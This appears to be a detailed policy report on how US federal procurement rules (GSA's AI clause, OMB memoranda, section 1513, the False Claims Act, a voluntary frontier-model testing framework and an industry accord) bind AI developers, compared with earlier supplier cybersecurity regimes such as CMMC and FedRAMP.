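The firm must also use best efforts to investigate its AI subcontractors. It can rely partly on their written attestations and on existing evidence such as FedRAMP materials. It remains responsible for carrying out the clause even when it has to rely on what the developer tells it.

The duty reaches the developer through flow-down, which means the final clause requires the firm to pass on the relevant terms to any subcontractor that handles government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating AI. The developer meets that description because it runs the model on the letters. National Law Review's *FAR 52.222-90 and the ‘Outside the United States’ Exception* notes that the government's common purchasing rules define "subcontractor" broadly enough to include any vendor that supplies a prime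 contractor, although the boundary is not always clear in practice.

The developer is bound only if it accepts the terms. Its promise is to the firm, so the agency normally could not sue the developer for breach of contract. If the developer insists on its standard commercial terms, the firm must find another model or give up the order. The clause may also lead the developer to seek FedRAMP certification, because the letters generally have to stay on agreed premises or an authorised service unless the contracting officer consents in writing.

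The result changes if the firm uses the same model through a cloud host and the developer never receives the letters. The host then handles the government data, so the firm must pass the terms to the host. The terms do not flow down to the developer because, although it may have trained the model, it has not handled any data under the contract.

That follows from a choice GSA made after the June consultation. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) described the June terms as reaching the entire supply chain, including developers with no part in the main contract. BSA, a software industry association, objected that most LLM service providers would probably be unable to comply. PSC said passing the terms down the supply chain was unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia's Bruce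 Andrews wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

GSA largely adopted his view. This is sensible for a clause about data, because a developer that published its weights two years ago cannot report an incident on someone else's server. But the clause also constrains developers that sell through others the least, even though they know the most about how the model behaves.

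For fully open models, contractors need not pass down requirements on foreign ownership or control. A model is fully open if its developer publishes the architecture, code and data as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

### OMB's rules for using and buying AI

GSA wrote its clause after OMB issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Both are addressed to agencies, and neither covers AI in national security systems.

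Memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test the system and assess its likely effects before using it. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these conditions must stop using the AI for that purpose unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

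In the benefits example, M-25-21 would require much more if the tool recommended which appeals to reject than if it only summarised letters for an official who read them anyway, though the model could be identical in both cases. The memorandum regulates how the model is used, and it affects the developer mainly through the agency's requests for documents. GSA's March draft, for instance, required contractors to supply information for M-25-21's impact assessments.

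Memorandum M-25-22, which covers contracts, requires agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent, and to guard against dependence on one supplier. Agencies should also favour American AI. The GSA clause turns these aims into specific terms. For example, suppliers must let an agency export its data in open or standard formats so that the agency can move to a competitor.

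### The "Unbiased AI Principles"

President Trump's executive order 14319 of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. A model should be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and it should be ideologically neutral. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, issued that December, explains how to apply these principles and tells agencies to obtain documents such as the developer's acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training, limitations and test results. The order directs OMB to avoid, where practicable, making developers disclose their models' weights.

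GSA's first two drafts turned the principles into duties for suppliers. The March version described a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", and the June version prohibited suppliers from introducing partisan bias through training data or system instructions. These duties would have been hard to enforce fairly, because two officials could disagree about which sentence in an answer about immigration was ideological, and no technical test would settle the disagreement.

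The final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and requires the LLM to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, whose title quotes her. She said that the earlier requirement was technically and contractually unworkable, and that GSA could make only limited changes while the executive order remained in force.

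Some of the old approach remains. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods connected to the principles on request, and the government may test the model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. An administration could use the phrase to reject a supplier whose model gave answers officials disliked. If a contract is terminated for cause, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system, but GSA capped that liability at 25% of the order, which would be $500,000 on the $2 million order.

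### The Department of Energy's flow-down to all tiers

The Department of Energy has its own AI clause, which contractors must pass on to subcontractors at every tier. If a laboratory contractor bought a research tool from a software company that bought access to a model, the clause would have to be in both agreements to reach the model's developer.

This matters more at the Department of Energy than at most agencies because contractors operate nearly all of its national laboratories. A developer that sells to one of those laboratories usually contracts with the operator rather than the department, so a clause that covered only the department's direct contracts would not apply to the developer.

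### Section 1513 and the security of the model

Congress addressed the security of AI models themselves in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework is to cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI.

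The section covers model weights, because its definition of the technology includes the numerical parameters of trained models, along with source code and other components. The framework must deal with insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. Protection must be stronger where theft or tampering would do more harm to national security. Congress also told the Pentagon to consider that the most capable models may attract the most capable state attackers. RAND's scale for securing weights defines its top levels by these same attackers.

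The section can also apply to the developer's own facilities, although it sets no specific rule for laboratories or data centres. Its standards for physical security and staff conduct would have little effect if they applied only on Pentagon premises. The definition also covers the technology and its components, whereas FedRAMP's assessment scope depends on agency data. A research copy of a model that the Pentagon had bought could therefore need protection even if it never handled federal data.

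If a developer sold the Pentagon one model while testing a far more capable, unreleased successor, the Pentagon would not yet have acquired the successor, even though a thief might prefer to steal it. A security requirement for the first model would also help protect the second if the developer used the same systems to protect both, but section 1513 does not clearly require the developer to do that.

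Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write the framework, drawing on NIST's standards and on CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity. The Pentagon then has to put the requirements into its purchasing regulations or take similar action to bind suppliers. Congress called for a progress report by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law. Even after the Pentagon has written the framework and reported to Congress, developers will have no new obligations under section 1513 until the contracts they sign include the requirements.

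### When a broken promise becomes fraud

A contractor that breaks a security promise may lose its contract and may also be liable under the False Claims Act. The Act applies to a company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or knowingly uses a false statement that is material to such a claim. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, which gives a developer's engineers a reason to report fraud.

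Suppose the firm that summarises benefit appeals tells the agency that nobody will train on the letters, while its managers know that the developer's standard terms allow it. The firm's monthly invoice might then state the correct price and still be false in law, because the firm is seeking payment for a service while concealing a breach of an important condition. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of theory in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), at least where the claim makes specific statements about the service that the omission makes misleading.

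Managers cannot protect themselves by avoiding the facts, because the Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. But the GSA clause gives a firm 72 hours to report a violation, starting only when it actually knows of one. A firm that ignored obvious signs of trouble might therefore be liable for fraud without having missed a reporting deadline.

The developer can be liable too, even with no federal contract, because the Act covers anyone who knowingly *causes* another company to submit a false claim. If the developer gave the firm a false attestation about training, knowing the firm would use it to get paid by an agency, the government could pursue the developer directly. This partly makes up for the government's inability to sue the developer under the contract.

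The Justice Department has already used the Act against suppliers with poor cybersecurity. In March 2025 it announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. The company had reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 for its security controls. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company did not correct its report for almost a year. MORSECORP had also used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline.

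AI suppliers' promises will often be harder to prove false. An investigator can check a score of 104. But because an ordinary breach of contract is not fraud, a promise to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model objective is false only if the supplier did not intend to make those efforts or misrepresented what it had done. An inaccurate answer from the model does not prove either.

The government must also show that the falsehood was material to payment. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying despite actual knowledge of a violation, that is strong evidence the violation was not material. This gives suppliers a selfish reason to report problems promptly, because a later fraud case over weakened guardrails becomes much harder if the agency knew about the weakening and kept paying.

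### Three different aims

The contract rules serve three aims, and they differ greatly in how much they ask of a developer.

| Aim | Main duties | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Protect government data | GSA's limits on training, storage and access, with incident reports and deletion; M-25-22's contract terms | Binding when the developer handles the data and has accepted the terms |
| Protect the model | Section 1513's standards for weights, staff and physical security | Binding once the Pentagon puts the standards into the developer's contract |
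| Limit what the model does | GSA's efforts on accuracy and notice of weaker guardrails; OMB's neutrality principles and its practices for high-impact uses | Mostly documents, notices and reasonable efforts; the agency controls how it uses the model |

The GSA clause directly protects models that a supplier fine-tunes for an agency. The supplier must delete the fine-tuned weights when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The purpose is again to protect the government's data, since traces of it may remain in those weights. The developer keeps the base model, and the security duties in the March draft did not cover the base model's weights.

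The March bar on refusals is a rule on what a model does, but it would have limited the developer's power to restrict the model. A purchaser can use a contract to demand stronger safeguards or to remove them, but GSA's final clause mostly does neither. If a developer sells a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, the clause lets the agency test it and stop using it, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

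## Could government testing of frontier models become a condition of sale?

The US government already tests some frontier models before release, with their developers' agreement. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for this testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Agencies could still refuse to buy from developers that stay out of the framework, or favour bidders that join it. Jessica Tillipman argued in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that purchasing could make the framework compulsory in practice. As of early December 2026, no agency is known to have required or rewarded participation.

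### What the executive order says

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that led CISA to issue BOD 26-04. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to produce a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The work fell mainly to the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon.

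The classified process sets a threshold, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models have crossed it.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners' early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, so they might include banks or power companies.

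The 30 days end with this limited release, which may come well before the public one. If a developer plans to give a model to several banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

Section 3 adds that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority.

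Industry helped shorten the review. A May draft gave the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the framework should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", a limit the order does not contain.

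### What officials have delivered

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that the government missed the deadline. The firm also says, more carefully, that the date passed "without a publicly confirmed framework", which is compatible with the White House's account.

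Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The table compares their account with the order.

| Subject | The order | The framework, as Axios' sources describe it |
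|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of them clearly defined |
| Open models | No exemption | Excluded, with no restrictions after release |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a model close to public release |
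| Security during the review | Protection against cyber and insider risks, among others | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs |
| Officials involved | The NSA's director designates covered models | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |

If this account is right, a developer could release an open model that is very good at hacking without any review under the framework, even though nobody can recall the weights once they are downloaded. The security terms would go further than FedRAMP in protecting the model itself, at least for 30 days. It is unclear whether they apply to every copy the developer holds or only to the copy under review.

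Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials also promised companies a public event in August to promote the framework. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed basic uncertainties, such as which models the framework covers. By then a coalition from the left and right had asked for its release, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

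### The testing centre at Commerce

The government was testing frontier models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, not to be confused with CISA) is an office of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. Since 2024, CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release. In May 2026 Commerce announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also made agreements. CAISI also reported completing more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

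The order gave the NSA's director the power to designate covered models and left NIST with a consulting role. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models that summer, including GPT-5.6.

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, also has a direct connection to federal purchasing. In March 2026, about three months before the order, it signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support evaluations for USAi, the platform on which agencies test and adopt AI tools.

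### Three routes from voluntary to compulsory

Tillipman's argument starts from the difference between a licence and a purchase. A developer that failed to get a licence could not release its model at all, whereas a developer that fails to meet a purchasing condition can still sell to everyone except the government. Agencies need no licensing power to set such a condition. She describes three ways it could come about:

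- Congress could write the condition into a purchasing law. Her model is section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers had to document that their products complied, and other large buyers began to ask for the same documents. Suppliers then found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain two versions.
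- The executive branch could put the condition into its purchasing rules. OMB can issue a memorandum, and agencies can turn it into contract terms before any formal rulemaking. The "Unbiased AI Principles" took this path from executive order to contract. The Department of Energy now treats compliance with them as "material" to a supplier's eligibility for award and payment.
- A single agency could put the condition into a solicitation, the document that invites bids. A contracting officer could also consider participation when deciding whether a bidder is responsible enough to receive the contract, if it bears on matters such as security or performance. A main contractor could demand the same commitment from the company that supplies its model.

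The condition can be a pass/fail requirement, which Tillipman calls a "floor", or an advantage in the evaluation of bids, which Tillipman calls a "discriminator". Suppose an agency wants a tool that finds flaws in its software. It scores bids out of 100, with 10 points for taking part in the government's testing. Developer A does not take part and earns 84 of the other 90 points. Developer B takes part and earns 79 of the other 90, so B wins by 89 to 84. If the agency had made participation pass/fail, it would have rejected A's bid without comparing the products.

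Tillipman thinks the evaluation advantage is often more powerful at first than a pass/fail requirement, because developers change their behaviour to win contracts before anyone announces a requirement. Once most bidders take part in testing, an agency can make participation pass/fail with little disruption.

She also explains why agencies would want such a condition. Most purchasing teams lack the expertise, test environments and classified information to judge whether a model is dangerous. No official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a major cyber incident, and a record of government testing helps the official defend the choice.

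The argument is hard to apply to the framework Axios' sources describe, which excludes open models and many less advanced ones. An agency that awarded points for participation would therefore penalise some bidders because their models were too weak to need review. The agency could apply the condition only to covered models, but the order does not require the NSA to tell contracting officers which models those are. The points would also do little to distinguish between the leading developers if all of them took part. They would mostly hurt newcomers and companies that officials had not briefed.

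### Is FedRAMP a good guide?

Tillipman expects the framework to develop as FedRAMP did, which began as OMB guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and was finally written into statute. She finds the same pattern in the Pentagon's CMMC scheme, which she traces to a 2010 executive order on sensitive unclassified information. Defence contracts can now require a particular CMMC level.

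These cases show that a government programme can become a purchasing requirement, but they do not show how often this happens, because a list of successful programmes leaves out those that stayed voluntary or faded away. FedRAMP also took eleven years to go from memorandum to statute, so the lack of a requirement six months after the order is weak evidence against her prediction.

A more important difference is that FedRAMP examines whether a service will protect the buyer's data, while the NSA's process measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. Data protection matters to every agency that uses a service, but cyber capability matters much less to an agency that wants to summarise letters. An agency that wants to find flaws in its software might even prefer a covered model, because the designation would suggest that the model is good at finding them.

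Tillipman says that the designation is a risk label, not a seal of approval, but that it can still affect sales. The order itself gives the designation one possible commercial benefit, because Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

### Has any agency made testing a condition?

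No known solicitation, contract clause or agency policy requires or rewards participation in the framework. Tillipman cited none in June. TechTarget wrote that government contractors might have to take part as an "unofficial requirement", but gave no example. Such a provision could exist unnoticed, since agencies issue thousands of solicitations and do not publish the classified ones.

The documents most likely to make government testing a condition of sale do not appear to do so. Published analyses of GSA's final AI clause, including Legal 500's, mention no duty to submit a model for government testing. On 27 October GSA announced a new agreement with Anthropic that offers a 40% discount on usage of Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports no testing condition in it. CAISI's memorandum with GSA comes closer, because it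 connects government evaluation to USAi, a platform that agencies use to choose AI. But helping agencies evaluate products is different from excluding products that CAISI has not tested, and Tillipman does not claim that USAi excludes them.

NSPM-11, a national security memorandum issued days after the order, shows how a stronger condition might look. According to Tillipman, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies. This also applies to contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. She does not say that staying out of the testing framework would count as such conduct.

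The government did obtain a promise of early access under pressure that summer, but through export controls. On 12 June the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before sharing two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national, including its own employees. Spencer Fane says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls almost 20 days later, after Anthropic agreed to measures that included giving the government access to its frontier models before release. Commerce kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments.

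On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, concludes that developers now take part in the scheme under an implicit threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary licensing regime in practice. It is hard to tell from outside why OpenAI agreed, but the Anthropic case shows that the government can push a developer towards testing without using its position as a customer.

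This weakens the case that purchasing is the main source of pressure. Tillipman wrote after Commerce had imposed the controls on Anthropic, but she attributes developers' cooperation partly to an earlier dispute. In that dispute, the government tried to exclude Anthropic as a supplier after they disagreed over contract terms. Both episodes could have influenced the other developers. A contract condition could also remain in force after current circumstances change, since it would apply to every new purchase and would not depend on an official deciding to act against one company.

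### What stands in the way

The order's disclaimer is a weaker obstacle than it appears. It says that section 3 does not authorise a licensing requirement for the release of models. A rule that agencies will buy only tested models would not obviously conflict with this, because developers could still release untested ones. A contract that required a supplier to submit all its future models before releasing them to anyone would be much closer to preclearance. Even then, the developer probably could not enforce the disclaimer in court, because under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights. It would have to argue that the agency lacked the legal power to impose the term.

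Industry resistance has had more effect. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony for the order after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, and the version Trump signed 12 days later had the shorter review period. Defence contractors narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to GSA's revised AI clause in August (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*), and GSA narrowed it again in September.

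Tillipman replies that companies can fight one visible rule more easily than terms scattered across thousands of solicitations. She is probably right, but scattered terms would also vary in strictness, and a developer could avoid the strictest agencies while selling to others.

Some developers, however, support testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic praised it too. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The article adds that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. A purchasing condition could have the same effect, and the leading developers might accept one that they already met and smaller rivals did not.

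Agencies want new models, which is another obstacle to a pass/fail condition. Business Today reports Anthropic's claim that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, but notes that nobody has independently verified the company's figures. Testing before release need not make agencies wait longer than other customers, but if a developer refused to take part, agencies would have to go without a model that private companies could use. Giving tested models an advantage when agencies evaluate bids is the more likely first step. Agencies would find this easier to accept because they could still choose an untested model that was clearly better.

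### The objection to a classified standard

Tillipman accepts that the government should keep test questions and attack methods secret, since developers could otherwise prepare their models for the test. She objects to keeping the standard itself secret when it may determine who wins federal contracts.

If a developer loses a contract because an agency rated it poorly for cyber risk after the NSA designated its model, it could challenge the terms of the solicitation or the way the agency scored the bids. But it might never see the threshold its model crossed or the results behind the decision, whereas a cloud provider that fails to get FedRAMP certification can read the rules it failed to meet. The developer also could not have avoided the designation by staying out of the framework, because the order does not require the NSA's director to wait for a developer to volunteer a model.

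She would have CAISI publish a common testing method and let accredited outside assessors carry out the tests under secure conditions. The NSA would supply classified threat details in a confidential annex. Spreading the work among several assessors would also avoid giving one institution early access to every powerful model, which would make that institution an attractive target for spies.

The administration had a plausible reason for choosing the NSA, which knows more about advanced cyberattacks than a civilian standards office does. If the threshold were published, a developer might adjust a model to score just below it. Accredited assessors would have a conflict of interest if developers hired and paid them, as cloud providers do under FedRAMP. But none of this justifies leaving a developer with no way to contest a designation that makes it lose a contract. The government could keep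 the evidence secret and still let a reviewer with a security clearance examine it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The monitoring is to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and to prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

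The accord has no apparent link to purchasing. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text, which sets no condition for federal contracts. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) discusses government contracting only in connection with two executive orders Trump issued the same day, one on the government's terminology for AI and one on a website for public services. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops.

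Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports no purchasing condition among these commitments.

An agency could still ask bidders for an auditor's report and give credit for a good one. For now it would struggle to compare the reports, because the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have agreed to coordinate their work through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. If they settle on common standards, an agency could cite them in a solicitation.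 A developer that repeated its promises in a bid would then risk a fraud case if it knew they were false.

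## Did earlier purchasing rules make suppliers more secure?

Agencies have used contracts and certifications to demand better cybersecurity from their suppliers for more than a decade. Suppliers that wanted the business mostly signed the required statements or obtained the certificates, but it is much less clear that they became harder to break into. Auditors found defence contractors that had not done what they had promised, and the best evidence of faster repairs to security flaws comes from federal agencies following CISA's orders, rather than from companies following contracts.

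### Defence contractors and CMMC

Defence contractors hold a lot of information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of military equipment. By 2017 the Pentagon required them to protect it with the controls in a NIST publication, SP 800-171. At first, a contractor only had to attest that it complied.

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Pentagon between March 2015 and June 2018, and the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. According to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), the auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but could evaluate the contracts of only nine. The Pentagon's inspector general found deficiencies at all nine (DoD OIG, 2019). The problems included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), vulnerabilities that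 contractors had not found or fixed, and poor protection of data on removable drives.

Nine companies are too few to estimate how common these failures were across the industry, but later evidence also suggests that many suppliers fell short. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers in which 70% claimed to comply on the basis of their own assessments, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. It also cites a 2022 Pentagon report on 117 suppliers that had together left hundreds of requirements unmet. That result is less damning, because it could mean only a few failures per company out of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171.

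The inspector general was still finding such weaknesses years after the rule took effect. In November 2023 the office published a special report on the most common ones, based on five audits since 2018, according to National Law Review. MORSECORP's inflated security score, which led to a fraud settlement in 2025, was an extreme example of a common problem.

After the 2019 audit, the Pentagon created three levels of assessment. A supplier's assessment of its own security gave the Pentagon low confidence, a review of the supplier's security plan and an interview gave medium confidence, and an on-site inspection gave high confidence. In September 2020 an interim rule required contracting officers to verify that suppliers had put the controls in place. But DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) notes that the rule applied only to contracts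 that the Pentagon awarded or extended after 30 November 2020, so a supplier in the middle of a long contract could continue without a check. Two of the 2019 audit's recommendations were still open in May 2025, according to DoD OIG.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was more ambitious. Under the Pentagon's original plan, most suppliers would have needed an on-site inspection by a private assessment firm before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the bureaucracy. Frank Kendall, later Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private firms would decide which companies could bid, a decision he considered the government's to make. After about 850 public comments, the Pentagon reduced the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

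The Pentagon still required audits for suppliers with the more sensitive information, which was a reasonable way to choose whom to audit. But the change left about 143,000 companies assessing themselves, a method that had already proved unreliable.

Cost was one reason for the retreat. Schoemaker reports government estimates of about $14,300 a year for a company that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that needs certification. Across some 80,000 companies, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year. A small machine shop with $200,000 of Pentagon work a year would spend nearly a fifth of that income on certification. These estimates cover only the cost of proving compliance, not the cost of the security controls that protect the information.

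The Pentagon began putting CMMC levels into new contracts on 10 November 2025. It relied mainly on self-assessments in the first year and scheduled wider use of outside certification from 10 November 2026. If it kept to that schedule, the stricter stage began less than a month ago, and it is too soon to tell whether certified companies suffer fewer break-ins. Seven years after the audit, CMMC has changed what suppliers must do to win contracts, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made them more secure.

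### The software attestation

In 2020, Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through software from SolarWinds. President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021. In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to collect a signed statement from each company whose software they used, attesting that the company followed certain practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, such as building its software in a protected environment where an intruder could not easily insert malicious code.

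The White House approved a common form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. OMB's director ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called it a set of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also argued that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own risks and had ignored insecure hardware.

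Lipner, the executive director of the software security industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden, writing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". SAFECode's main concern was that the attestation covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. Lipner thought any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already.

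If he is right, the form changed little at the best companies. It could have improved security at weaker ones, but those companies had the most reason to sign it without complying, as many defence contractors had done. Vought offered no evidence that the attestation had failed, and no known study shows that it worked.

Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security requirements. They may keep using the form or ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. Software makers could therefore face different demands from different agencies. The government created FedRAMP to solve this problem for cloud services.

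The attestation was also easy to withdraw because it rested on OMB memoranda. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Companies have less reason to spend money on meeting a rule they expect to disappear, so the attestation's short life may weaken the next rule that OMB makes by memorandum.

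### Do deadlines lead to faster repairs?

CISA's deadlines for fixing flaws in the KEV catalog are easier to evaluate, because anyone can check for many of the flaws by scanning the internet. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) compared federal agencies with other organisations. He works for Bitsight, which sells ratings of organisations' security.

Bitsight scanned the systems of 1.4 million organisations during 2023 for 195 flaws, about a fifth of those in the catalog. Edwards then used survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients take to recover or die. Because the method can include patients who are still ill when a study ends, Edwards could include flaws that nobody had fixed by the end of the year.

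Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a flaw by CISA's deadline, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time, compared with 34.2% elsewhere.

The study does not prove that CISA's order, BOD 22-01, caused the difference. It has no measurements from before the order took effect in 2021. Edwards also found that large organisations fix these flaws faster than small ones. Most federal agencies are large, and he does not say that he adjusted for size. But governments as a whole, including state and local ones that CISA cannot command, were among the slowest groups in the study. Being public bodies is therefore unlikely to explain why federal agencies were faster.

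Bitsight could see only flaws that were visible from the internet, and it left cloud companies and other service providers out of the sample. The study therefore supports deadlines for agencies but offers little evidence on whether the same deadlines would work as a condition of certification. FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules, which become mandatory on 7 December 2026, could provide the first good test of deadlines for cloud providers.

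### What had FedRAMP tested at Microsoft?

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to the Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador to China and hundreds of other people. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of government and private experts that studied major incidents for DHS. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers did it.

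When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked signatures let the hackers use it to open business and agency accounts too.

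Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm for old keys that were still active. Microsoft did not detect the theft. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert to search them. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

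The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept a database of many of the passes it issued, so it could reject one it had not issued.

According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had already approved the product involved, GCC, a version of Microsoft's cloud for government customers. It is unclear whether any FedRAMP assessor had examined the consumer key system. An assessor could easily have thought it irrelevant, since consumer keys were not supposed to open government mailboxes. Microsoft's separate system for business accounts replaced its keys automatically, so an assessor who looked only there would have found good practice.

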